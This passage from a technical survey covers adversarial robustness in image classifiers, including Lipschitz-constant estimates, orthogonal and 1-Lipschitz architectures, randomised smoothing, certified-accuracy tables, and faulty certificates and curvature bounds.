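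Yang and colleagues also compared networks trained in six ways. Ordinary training uses only clean images. Gradient regularisation adds a penalty on the squared length of the loss gradient, and locally linear regularisation penalises the difference between the loss and its linear approximation near the image. Adversarial training uses only attacked images. Robust self-training adds λ times the loss on the attacked image to the loss on the clean one, and TRADES instead adds β times the largest change in output that an attack can find.

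For each test image x, they ran a ten-step gradient search for the point x′ in the permitted ball that maximises ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞, where f(x) is the vector of scores. They estimated the Lipschitz constant by averaging the largest ratios found across the images, and measured robust accuracy with a ten-step attack.

| Training | CIFAR-10: clean % | robust % | constant | Restricted ImageNet: clean % | robust % | constant |
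|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8 | 0.0 | 425.7 | 93.5 | 7.9 | 32,229 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.7 | 21.3 | 28.5 | 88.5 | 62.1 | 887 |
| Locally linear regularisation | 91.4 | 22.1 | 94.7 | 93.4 | 52.6 | 4,796 |
| Robust self-training, λ = 0.5 | 85.1 | 39.6 | 20.7 | 92.0 | 79.2 | 452 |
| Robust self-training, λ = 1 | 84.6 | 40.9 | 23.2 | 92.1 | 79.7 | 355 |
| Robust self-training, λ = 2 | 83.9 | 41.8 | 23.8 | 91.1 | 81.4 | 394 |
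| Adversarial training | 83.5 | 43.5 | 26.2 | 90.3 | 82.3 | 288 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 85.0 | 43.7 | 28.0 | 92.3 | 79.9 | 2,145 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.6 | 46.6 | 22.4 | 90.8 | 82.3 | 397 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5 | 48.6 | 13.1 | 88.9 | 82.1 | 201 |

On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gives a Lipschitz constant of 426 and no robust accuracy, while the seven networks trained on attacked inputs have constants of 28 or less and robust accuracies between 40% and 49%.

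The pattern does not always hold in closer comparisons. On CIFAR-10, gradient regularisation and TRADES with β = 1 have almost the same constant, but their robust accuracies are 21% and 44%. On Restricted ImageNet, the constant for TRADES with β = 1 is more than twice that for gradient regularisation, yet its robust accuracy is 18 percentage points higher. Across all ten networks, the rank correlation between a small constant and high robust accuracy is 0.68 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on Restricted ImageNet, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Among the seven networks trained on attacked inputs, it falls to 0.11 and 0.39. Seven networks with one training run each are too few to rule out a correlation within this group, but most of the correlation across all ten comes from the difference between networks trained on attacked inputs and the other three.

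Some of the mismatch between robustness and Lipschitz constants is due to a weak attack. Under a stronger attack that targets each wrong class in turn, the accuracy of locally linear regularisation on CIFAR-10 fell from 22% to 15%. This put it below gradient regularisation, at 19%, as expected from their Lipschitz constants, but the exceptions involving TRADES remained.

The scale of the scores may explain more of the difference in constants. If the search found the true maximum, the constant multiplied by the perturbation size limits how much the scores can change. On CIFAR-10 this limit averages about 13 for ordinary training and 0.4 for TRADES with β = 6. Whether a change of 0.4 is harmless depends on the margins, which the estimated constant does not measure.

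Comparing each method with and without dropout, which switches off random units during training, gives more support to the Lipschitz account. Yang and colleagues did this on SVHN and CIFAR-10 for adversarial training, robust self-training and two versions of TRADES. The Lipschitz constant and robust accuracy moved in opposite directions in all eight comparisons. With dropout, the constant fell and robust accuracy rose in six of them, while the constant rose and robust accuracy fell slightly in the other two, both on CIFAR-10. For TRADES with β = 6 on SVHN, for example, the constant fell from 5.2 to 3.3 and robust accuracy rose from 58% to 63%. But dropout also helps networks generalise to new images, and this could have improved both.

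A very small constant can also be a sign of underfitting. On MNIST with a small network, raising β from 3 to 6 cut the constant from 7.8 to 2.9, but clean accuracy fell from 99.0% to 97.5% and robust accuracy from 96.7% to 93.7%. Training accuracy also fell, so the network was underfitting. A larger network with β = 6 had an even smaller constant, 1.4, and the highest robust accuracy, 98.7%, so the penalty was too strong for the small network but not for the task.

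### The gap between upper and lower estimates

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, tracked the Lipschitz constant of networks that were not trained to be robust. Their lower bound is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian (the matrix of gradients of all the scores) across the training inputs they checked. Their upper bound is the product of the layer norms.

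Both estimates grow during training. Training a network with 256 hidden units on MNIST1D, a set of signals with 40 coordinates, increased the lower estimate 63-fold and the upper one 66-fold. With 65,536 hidden units, they grew 40-fold and 10-fold. The constant also grew under a squared-error loss, which, unlike cross-entropy, does not reward ever larger scores. Some growth is unavoidable, because an untrained network gives almost the same scores to every input and has to become steeper to tell the classes apart.

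For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the lower estimate of the Lipschitz constant rose from 148 with 5 channels in the first layer to 756 with 10, then fell to 106 with 40. The peak lies near the size at which a network can only just fit its training data. Test loss peaks there too, a pattern known as double descent. Ordinarily trained networks can therefore differ sevenfold in steepness because of size alone, so comparisons between robust and ordinary networks need to hold the architecture fixed.

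Label noise can also raise or lower the Lipschitz constant. Khromov and Singh shuffled between 0% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels. The lower estimate rose with the amount of noise while the network could still memorise the wrong labels, and fell once it no longer could. In the extreme case, a network that learns nothing from random labels gives every input the same scores, so its constant is zero. As on MNIST, a falling constant may only mean that the network no longer fits the data.

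For large networks, the upper estimate is far larger than the lower one. For ResNet50, a standard ImageNet network with 50 layers, the upper estimate was around 10²⁷ before training, and after training it exceeded the lower one by about 40 orders of magnitude. With a constant of 10²⁷, a margin of 10 would guarantee robustness only within a radius of roughly 10⁻²⁶. Vision transformers have no finite upper estimate, because standard attention layers are not Lipschitz over unrestricted inputs.

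The product of layer norms, a loose upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, often fails to rank networks correctly. In small fully connected networks after training, the fitted trends imply that doubling the depth multiplies the upper estimate by about 10 and the lower one by about 4. Before training, doubling the depth raises the upper estimate by about a quarter, while the lower one falls by more than 80%. In the last 30 of ResNet50's 90 passes through the training data, the fitted trends imply that the upper estimate grows about 20-fold and the lower one by about a fifth. Inferring that a network is fragile from a huge product, or that a change made it more robust from a fall in the product, therefore requires separate evidence about how steep the function itself is.

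Khromov and Singh think the lower estimate is much closer to the true Lipschitz constant. In a two-dimensional problem with three classes, the lower estimate was 136 and the upper one 389, and a search over a million points covering the whole input region found a maximum of 144. The network was steepest along the decision boundary, close to training points. For ResNet18 on ImageNet, they averaged pairs of the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms, and the norms at these blends were typically less than twice those at ordinary training images.

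This is good evidence about steepness near the data, but it can't rule out very narrow ramps of the kind Goodfellow built, because a million points are extremely sparse in a space with 150,528 coordinates. For ResNet18, the lower estimate was about 279 over all the training images, so any valid global constant for the score vector must be at least that large. At a margin of 10, a guarantee based on one global constant therefore cannot exceed an ℓ2 radius of about 0.025, however the constant is computed.

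### Compressible networks and confident inputs

Compression provides another test, because it changes a network's steepness for reasons unrelated to robustness. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) studied networks whose layers can be compressed with little loss because a few neurons or a few singular values dominate the weight matrix. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions. Take a matrix with 100 singular values whose squares add up to 1. If all are equal, each is 0.1, and the matrix shortens every vector to a tenth of its length. If only one is nonzero, it equals 1, and the matrix preserves length in one direction and sends all perpendicular directions to zero. The squares still add up to 1, but the most sensitive direction is ten times as sensitive as before.

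If an attacker aligns a perturbation with this direction, it is stretched by the full amount, while most of the image's content is stretched much less. Barsbey and colleagues proved bounds that describe this effect for whole networks. A few dominant neurons raise the bound for ℓ∞ perturbations, and a few dominant singular values raise the bound for ℓ2 perturbations. They kept the overall size of the weights as a separate factor, since rescaling a matrix changes its norm but not its compressibility. In their experiments, compressible networks were more vulnerable however they had been made compressible, and adversarial training did not remove the effect.

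These results are better evidence that steepness helps cause vulnerability than a comparison of training methods is, because the experimenters changed the structure of the weights and robustness fell as they had predicted. The evidence is still indirect, because a higher upper bound on the Lipschitz constant does not prove that the constant itself is higher, and compressing a network may also change which features of the image it uses.

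Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, prove that a classifier can be confident at a point x₀, with an arbitrarily large margin and an arbitrarily low loss, and still have an arbitrarily large local Lipschitz constant there. In their linear example, one score is A − n u·(z − x₀), where z is the input and u is a unit vector, and the other score is always 0. At x₀ the margin is A and the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᴬ), while the local Lipschitz constant is n in every ball around x₀.

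The adversarial distance in this example is A/n. With n = 1,000, the distance is 0.01 when A = 10, although the loss is only 0.00005, and the distance is 1 when A = 1,000. So here too the constant matters only relative to the margin.

Asante and colleagues used the idea to decide which images to attack during adversarial training. They divided the change in scores between an image and an altered copy (flipped, shifted or partly erased) by the distance between the two. This ratio is a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant over a ball that contains the copy, but such alterations usually move an image much further than an attacker may. On CIFAR-10, attacking only the 20% of images with the highest ratios gave a robust accuracy of 38.5%, compared with 32.0% for a random 20% and 36.1% for attacking every image. The comparison with random selection is more informative, because the 36.1% is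 well below the 46% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017. It suggests that steepness helps to identify useful training examples, but it does not show that the resulting networks are less steep. The median ratio rose from 0.18 to 0.24 between the eighth and sixteenth passes through the data.

### What could produce the correlation

Yang and colleagues may have found a correlation because a small constant makes networks robust. But training on attacked inputs may also separately lower the constant and move the boundary away from the data. This is easy to imagine for TRADES, which penalizes the change in output within the ball, a quantity close to the numerator of the estimated constant. A low estimate for TRADES shows that training reduced this change, but not whether the reduction or some other effect of training made the network robust.

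The estimated Lipschitz constant may also reflect the attack. By the margin bound, a successful attack on an image the network classifies confidently guarantees a large constant near that image. The search for the steepest point also uses gradients, in the same ball and with the same number of steps as the attack, so both could fail on a network with uninformative gradients, which would then appear flat as well as robust.

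Khromov and Singh measured the Jacobian at attacked training images instead of clean ones in six CIFAR-10 networks of different widths, and the largest norm changed by at most 6% in either direction. The maximum over a training set apparently depends little on whether the images were attacked. But Yang and colleagues used an average over images, which could behave differently. The six networks also had ordinary training.

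Gradient regularisation comes closest to separating the explanations, since it reduces steepness without training on attacked inputs. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the Lipschitz constant from 426 to 28.5 and raised robust accuracy from 0% to 21%, or 19% under the stronger attack, but clean accuracy fell by 13 points. TRADES, which does train on attacked inputs, reached 44% robust accuracy with the same constant. This suggests that lower steepness helps and that training on attacked inputs has a further benefit that the constant does not measure, though different margins could also explain the gap.

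A better experiment would compare three groups of networks with similar clean accuracy, using several training runs per group. The first group would limit the Lipschitz constant through the architecture, the second would train on adversarial examples, and the third would do both. The experiment would take the constants from proven local bounds, which involve no attack, and divide them by the margins before comparing them. If adversarially trained networks are robust because this ratio is low, networks with the same ratio should be about equally robust, whichever method produced it. If adversarial training works in some other way, it should still raise robust accuracy when the ratio is held fixed. If the gradient-search estimate of the constant merely reflects the attack, the correlation between the constant and robustness should vanish when proven bounds are used instead. Such bounds are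 tight only for fairly small networks, so for now the experiment is feasible on MNIST or CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet.

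## Training networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

If steepness helps make networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, lowering the Lipschitz constant during training should move the decision boundary away from the data. Methods differ in how strictly they bound the constant and in how they handle the margins.

The mildest intervention is to penalise the input gradient of the loss, as in the gradient regularisation that Yang and colleagues tested. This flattens the loss at the training images, but it can miss steep scores because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss nearly vanishes wherever the network is confident. If a two-class score difference is 20 and its slope is 100, the slope of the loss is only about 100e⁻²⁰, or 0.0000002. Penalising the Jacobian of the scores avoids this problem. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026)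 describes a version by Hoffman and colleagues that needs less computation, because it estimates the size of the Jacobian from random combinations of the scores instead of computing a gradient for each class. Neither penalty yields a certificate of robustness, since a network can be flat at every training image and steep a short distance away.

### Constraining the layers

A certificate requires an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant that holds everywhere, usually the product of the layer norms. Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues proposed in 2018 for image generators, divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value. A matrix with singular values 4, 2 and 0.4 becomes one with 1, 0.5 and 0.1. The new matrix doesn't stretch any direction, but the directions with smaller singular values have been scaled down too. A signal that is scaled by 0.5 in each of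 ten layers shrinks to about a thousandth of its size.

Parseval networks (Cisse and colleagues, 2017) add the penalty (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss for each weight matrix W, which pushes every singular value of W towards 1. The norm here is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certifiable networks, works out the effect of the penalty alone. With β and the learning rate both at ½, each step replaces a singular value s by s(1 + (1 − s²)/2), so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. In real training the classification loss opposes the penalty. The singular values end up only close to 1, so the Lipschitz constant is only roughly 1.

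A square matrix whose singular values are all 1 is orthogonal, so it rotates or reflects its input without changing any length. An orthogonal layer stretches no direction more than another, so neighbouring layers cannot be misaligned. This removes the main reason the product of layer norms overestimates the network's Lipschitz constant.

In most recent networks, the optimiser adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and a fixed formula turns θ into an orthogonal weight matrix. One such formula is the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which in two dimensions is a rotation whose angle depends on θ. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, where V has fewer columns than rows. If V has a single column, this matrix is a reflection, which reverses the part of the input that lies along V and leaves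 the rest unchanged. The formula needs no iterative approximation, whereas some other methods cut off an infinite series and can produce layers with a Lipschitz constant slightly above 1. These formulas can produce only some of the orthogonal matrices. The Cayley transform, another popular choice, cannot produce one that has −1 as an eigenvalue, as Luo and colleagues point out, and the matrices of Lai and colleagues have no eigenvalues except 1 and −1.

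Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, keep the weights themselves orthogonal throughout training, without the formula. They remove from each gradient the part that would change lengths, then take a small step along the set of orthogonal matrices. They use a short truncated series to compute the step quickly. After each pass through the data, they replace every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

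Convolutions, which slide a small filter across the image, are harder to constrain. Lai and colleagues apply their formula frequency by frequency after a Fourier transform. Hu and colleagues avoid filters and instead shift some channels of the image by one position, horizontally or vertically. They justify this with a theorem that a filter acting on one channel, with the image wrapped around at its edges, preserves all lengths only if it has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. The theorem requires the filter to be small compared with the image, a condition they leave out. On a ring of four pixels, for example, the filter (−½, ½, ½, ½) also preserves all lengths. The conclusion still holds for the usual 3 × 3 filters, so the constraint rules out blurring and edge detection within a channel, which both change lengths.

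The activation function matters too. A ReLU discards negative values, and gradients shrink as they pass back through it. The pair-sorting unit in the networks of Béthune and colleagues only reorders its inputs, so gradients keep their length. LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. These two operations are closely related. If a pair (a, b) is rotated into (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2, the first value is replaced by its absolute value, and the pair is rotated back, the result is the larger number followed by the smaller. ReLUs can still work in this setting. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb that 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded closed region if they add each layer's input to its output. The proof covers functions with a single output, and nobody seems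 to know whether it extends to a vector of class scores.

### From scores to a radius

Suppose a network with an ℓ2 constant of 1 gives an image scores of 2.1 for cat, 1.4 for dog and less for everything else, so the margin is 0.7. The most efficient attack lowers the cat score and raises the dog score by the same amount a. This moves the score vector by a√2, and because the constant is 1, the perturbation must be at least that long. The two scores are equal when a is 0.35, so no perturbation shorter than 0.7/√2 ≈ 0.495 can change the decision. If the best available bound on the constant were 10, the certified radius would be 0.0495.

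Papers on Lipschitz networks usually report certified accuracy at ℓ2 perturbation sizes of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. The cat image would count as certified at all three. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two real networks. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin fell to zero at a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network certified a radius of 0.24 with a margin of only about 0.34, calculated from the formula.

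Since a 1-Lipschitz network can still have tiny margins, the training loss has to demand larger ones. The hinge loss does so directly: if M is the margin of the correct class, the loss is max(0, √2Lε − M), which reaches zero exactly when the network has certified the example at size ε. Many recent networks use a smoother version. They subtract an offset m from the correct score, divide all the scores by a temperature t, and apply cross-entropy. With two classes and a final multiplication by t, this gives

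t log(1 + e^(−(M − m)/t)).

The derivative of the loss with respect to M has magnitude 1/(1 + e^((M − m)/t)), which measures how strongly training increases an example's margin. When M exceeds m by 0.5, this magnitude is 0.7% of its maximum if t = 0.1, but 38% if t = 1. A high temperature therefore keeps enlarging the margins of examples that are already safe, while a low one concentrates training on misclassified examples. Brau and colleagues report that, as one would expect, higher temperatures raise certified accuracy at large radii and lower clean accuracy.

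GloRo (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) treats certification as classification with an extra, artificial class, whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2Lε. It trains the network on the enlarged set of classes with ordinary cross-entropy. In the cat example with ε = 72/255, the artificial score is 1.4 + 0.4 = 1.8. Cat's score of 2.1 is still the highest, so the certificate holds. With ε = 0.5, the artificial score is 2.107, just above 2.1, so the network abstains.

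Lai and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz network cannot give every example a large margin at once, so the loss should give less weight to examples that already have one. They multiply the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability of the correct class after the offset and temperature are applied. On CIFAR-100 this raised the median certified radius from 0.258 to 0.284. This result is better evidence for the method than their theoretical argument, which gives little support. Its bound on a network's capacity is proportional to the average norm of an image, which for photographs makes it far too large to be a meaningful limit.

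### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing smooths a network's decisions without constraining its weights. The standard form (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, classifies each copy with a base network, and returns the most common label. Heat flow averages a temperature distribution in the same way.

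Let p(x) be the probability that a noisy copy of x receives label A. The base network's label can change abruptly, but p changes gradually, because a perturbation δ only shifts the distribution of noisy copies. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new distributions largely overlap. For a given p, the shift lowers p the most when the region labelled A is a half-space and δ points straight at its boundary. If the boundary is a distance d from x, then p = Φ(d/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. After the shift, p is Φ((d − ‖δ‖)/σ). Φ⁻¹(p) falls by ‖δ‖/σ in this worst case, so it never changes by more. The score Φ⁻¹(p) therefore has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, however steep the base network is.

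The score of the runner-up B obeys the same limit, so the gap between the two closes at a rate of at most 2/σ. The decision cannot change within a radius of

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64) = 0.73. Doubling σ would double the radius if the probabilities stayed the same, but p_A usually falls because noisier images are harder to recognise.

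For a real network, one has to estimate these probabilities by sampling, so the certificate uses a lower confidence limit for p_A. If all of 1,000 noisy copies agree, the 99.9% limit is 0.993 and the radius cannot exceed about 2.5σ. With 100,000 copies, the maximum is about 3.8σ. Hu and colleagues report that certification takes thousands to tens of thousands of network evaluations per image, and that most studies certify at most 1,000 test images. With the usual settings, a certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being false. A 1-Lipschitz network needs only one evaluation per image, and its certificate is certain in exact arithmetic.

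Randomized smoothing shows especially clearly that a small Lipschitz constant is not enough for high certified accuracy. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) collects results for three earlier methods that use Laplace or uniform noise and certify in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 10% to 13% when the base network was trained on clean images, roughly the same as guessing among ten classes, and 56% to 70% when it was trained on noisy images. At any given noise level, the limit on how fast the averaged votes can change is the same for both kinds of network. The networks trained on noisy images do better because they can still recognise images after noise is added, so the correct class wins the vote by a clear margin.

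### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

For ℓ2 perturbations, smoothing and Lipschitz networks are the two leading approaches, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). Among networks with a built-in Lipschitz constant, LipNeXt appears to have the highest published figures as of October 2026, ahead of BRONet, by Lai and colleagues. The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10 and includes two older designs for comparison. "Generated" means the training set also included images from a diffusion model.

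| Network | Training images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley layers, 2021 | original | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| Almost-orthogonal layers, 2022 | original | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet, 68 million parameters | original | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, 64 million | original | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | original | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
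| BRONet, 68 million | generated | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million | generated | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

The almost-orthogonal network of 2022 has the lowest clean accuracy in the table and, among networks trained without generated images, the highest certified accuracy at 108/255. Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters without new data raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points and lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues attribute this kind of decline to overfitting on a small dataset, which is consistent with the large gains from generated images.

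On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with two billion parameters reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy for ℓ2 perturbations of size 36/255. BRONet, with 86 million parameters and generated images, reached 52.3% and 40.7%, so the much larger network gained only half a point of certified accuracy. For perturbations of size 1, Hu and colleagues trained a separate two-billion-parameter network, which reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 14.2% certified accuracy for the best earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison. Its clean accuracy was 16 points lower than that of the LipNeXt trained for the smaller size. Limited capacity may explain part of this drop. In a test on 400 of the ImageNet classes, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at size 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

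These figures are hard to compare with the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack. Brau and colleagues give 74% as the best empirical robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they state no norm or perturbation size, so the difference between that number and the certified figures isn't meaningful. Even within the ℓ2 norm, the RobustBench leaderboard tests at a perturbation size of 0.5, while the largest size in the table is 0.42. Without an attack on the same network at the same size, its clean accuracy is the only upper limit on its true robust accuracy. For the best LipNeXt at 108/255, the true robust accuracy is therefore between 55.8% (certified) and 92.7% (clean).

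### How much is due to the constant

An ordinary network has almost no certified accuracy by the layer-by-layer method, partly because the bound is very loose for such a network. The rise from nearly zero to 82% certified accuracy at a perturbation size of 36/255 therefore overstates how far the boundary has moved. The certificates still show that training can give one network a small Lipschitz constant, useful margins and good accuracy on photographs, and because they are proofs, this result can't be due to weak attacks. Testing whether ordinary networks are fragile because they are steep requires comparing both kinds of network under the same attack.

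Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, compared two plain fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, both with a clean accuracy of about 45%. One had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8. They divide each vector's length by the square root of its number of coordinates, so with 3,072 inputs and ten scores the bounds correspond to ordinary ℓ2 constants of at most 0.87 and 435. They then attacked 2,000 test images with ℓ2 perturbations of increasing size. The network with the low bound kept more of its accuracy under the larger perturbations. It gave the correct class a lower average probability on clean images, but that probability declined slowly under attack, while the other network's fell sharply.

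The lower probability means that the constrained network's scores were less spread out. Shrinking the scores does not move the boundary, so this alone cannot explain why the two networks lost accuracy at different rates. Uninformative gradients do not easily explain it either, because they are more likely in a network with very large scores and would have made the unconstrained network look more robust than it was. The two networks had equal clean accuracy, so the constrained one did not trade accuracy for robustness. This is among the better evidence that lowering the constant helps, but the networks were trained with different optimisers, which might affect robustness in some other way. The constrained network used Muon, whose updates to a weight matrix all have the same limited spectral norm, together with a step that trims only the largest singular values. The other used AdamW, the usual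 choice, with ordinary weight decay. An accuracy of 45% is also poor for CIFAR-10, so the result may not carry over to stronger networks.

Khan and colleagues compared three kinds of classifier attached to networks that turn an image into a list of features, training them with and without a Lipschitz penalty on the features. One of the classifiers picks the class of the nearest of a few learned prototypes. If the nearest prototype is 4 away and the nearest one of another class is 6 away, the features must move by at least 1 before the decision can change, because moving them changes each distance by no more than the size of the move. If the feature network has a Lipschitz constant of 2 in the region around the image, the image must move by at least 0.5. In general, if the decision can't change within a radius of ε in feature space, it can't change within ε/L in the input, where L is the feature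 network's constant in that region.

On MNIST, the prototype classifier with the penalty kept 52.9% accuracy under projected gradient descent with ε = 0.20, while all the networks without the penalty lost nearly all their accuracy. The experiment separates the effect of the penalty from that of the classifier, and both seem to help. But the penalty acts on pairs of inputs that differ by random Gaussian noise, and random directions rarely line up with the steepest one. With 784 pixels, a network could satisfy the penalty in a typical direction and still be up to about 28 times as steep in the worst one. Khan and colleagues accordingly call their robustness empirical. A proven bound would be needed to show that the feature network had become less steep in the direction an attacker would choose.

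All the orthogonal and almost-orthogonal networks in the CIFAR-10 table have the same Lipschitz bound of 1, but their certified accuracy at 108/255 ranges from 32% to 56% because the loss, architecture and data determine the margins. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) shows that training a 1-Lipschitz network with its scores divided by a temperature t is the same as training a network with a constant of 1/t on ordinary cross-entropy. Tuning the temperature with L fixed at 1 is therefore in effect tuning L, so a bound of 1 means little without the temperature.

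Chiron and colleagues found that limiting the Lipschitz constant during training is quite different from rescaling the scores afterward, which leaves robustness unchanged. They looked for the scale at which a network is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match how often it is right. A finished 1-Lipschitz network was best calibrated when its scores were multiplied by about 1.85. Among networks trained with different constants, the best calibrated had a constant of about 32. The two numbers would agree if the constant only set the units of the scores. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to the 1-Lipschitz network being much less accurate than the 32-Lipschitz one, which suggests that the limit affects what a network learns.

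LiST uses calibration to choose the Lipschitz constant automatically during training. After each pass through the data, it measures the network's calibration on held-out images, then lowers the constant if the network is overconfident or raises it if the network is underconfident. Runs from four different starting values ended at the same constant. Calibration is a sensible way to choose a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but it doesn't account for the size of the perturbations the user wants to guard against. LiST therefore keeps an adjustable offset in the loss that moves the trade-off towards robustness.

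These experiments support the claim that lowering a network's steepness relative to its margins is one effective way to move the decision boundary farther from the data. They don't show that a low Lipschitz constant is necessary for robustness. An adversarially trained network might also move the boundary farther away while keeping steep transitions in places that no permitted perturbation reaches, as tanh(100x) does between its two points.

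### Transformers

Standard transformer attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. They compute weights from products of pairs of input vectors and then apply those weights to the same vectors, so their steepness can grow with the size of the input. Newhouse and colleagues modified the attention and the connections between layers to give each component a finite Lipschitz bound, and kept the weight matrices within limits throughout training.

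A small transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted 60% of the tokens correctly on text by Shakespeare. On text from the internet, a transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21.2%, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. Matching the baseline required relaxing the limits until the bound was 10²⁶⁴.

That number is a very poor guide to how the network behaves. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the network's largest internal activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. The weights are under control, and only the layer-by-layer bound is huge. It remains unknown whether a transformer with a small true Lipschitz constant could match the baseline, or whether the approach is useful for certification. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

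### Faulty certificates and the choice of norm

A certificate also depends on correct software. The power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the weight matrix, approaches the spectral norm from below. Stopping it early makes the constant too small and the certified radius too large. For example, if a layer stretches one direction by 1 and another by 0.9, and the method starts halfway between them, the initial estimate is 0.951. If ten such layers make the same error, the radius comes out 65% too large. Other algorithms approach the norm from above, which avoids this problem. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable faults in the reference implementation of GloRo. In one demonstration, the implementation certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, even though an attack found adversarial examples within that distance. Rounding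 errors are also a concern for LipNeXt, which trains in low precision to save time.

A correct ℓ2 certificate still protects against only one kind of perturbation. On a CIFAR-10 image, a certificate of size 36/255 covers a change of 36 intensity levels to one colour value, or of one level to 1,296 of the 3,072 values. Converted to the ℓ∞ norm, the guarantee covers changes of only 0.65 of a level per value, less than the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. An ℓ2 size of 1 on an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values converts to almost the same figure. Conversion can still be competitive. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, applying it to Gaussian smoothing gives state-of-the-art certified accuracy in the ℓ∞ norm. However, covering the usual ℓ∞ size of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 by conversion requires an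 ℓ2 radius about four times the largest size in the table.

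## Curvature and local linearity

A Lipschitz constant limits how steep a score can be, but not how abruptly its slope can change. The function 1000x has a slope of 1,000 and no curvature. The function sin(1000x)/1000 is never steeper than 1, but its slope goes from 1 to −1 over a distance of about 0.003, and its second derivative reaches 1,000. In the optimisation literature, a function is "smooth" if the rate at which its slope changes is bounded, so 1000x is smooth despite being steep.

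The distinction matters because researchers have made two claims that seem to conflict. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear, but within five years other groups reported that making networks more linear made them more robust.

### A bound with two terms

Let g be the score difference between the predicted class and a rival, m its value at the input x (the margin, if the rival is the runner-up), and s the length of its gradient there. Let K be a limit on the spectral norm of its Hessian within the ball that the attacker may use. A perturbation δ of length ε follows the segment from x to x + δ. At a fraction t of the way along, the gradient has changed by at most Ktε, so its length is at most s + Ktε. Integrating ε(s + Ktε) from t = 0 to t = 1 gives

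|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ εs + ε²K/2.

The rival cannot win while the right-hand side is below m. Solving for ε gives

distance to the rival's boundary ≥ 2m / (s + √(s² + 2Km)),

as long as this radius stays inside the ball where K holds. With no curvature this is m/s, the formula for linear classifiers. With no slope at the input it is √(2m/K).

The table applies the bound to four functions of one coordinate t, with the input at t = 0 and a margin of 1.

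| Score difference | Slope at the input | Second derivative | Value at t = 0.01 | Bound | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 10t | −10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 − 5t − 50t² | −5 | −100 | 0.945 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 − 100t² | 0 | −200 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 − 10t + 30t² | −10 | 60 | 0.903 | 0.08 | no boundary |

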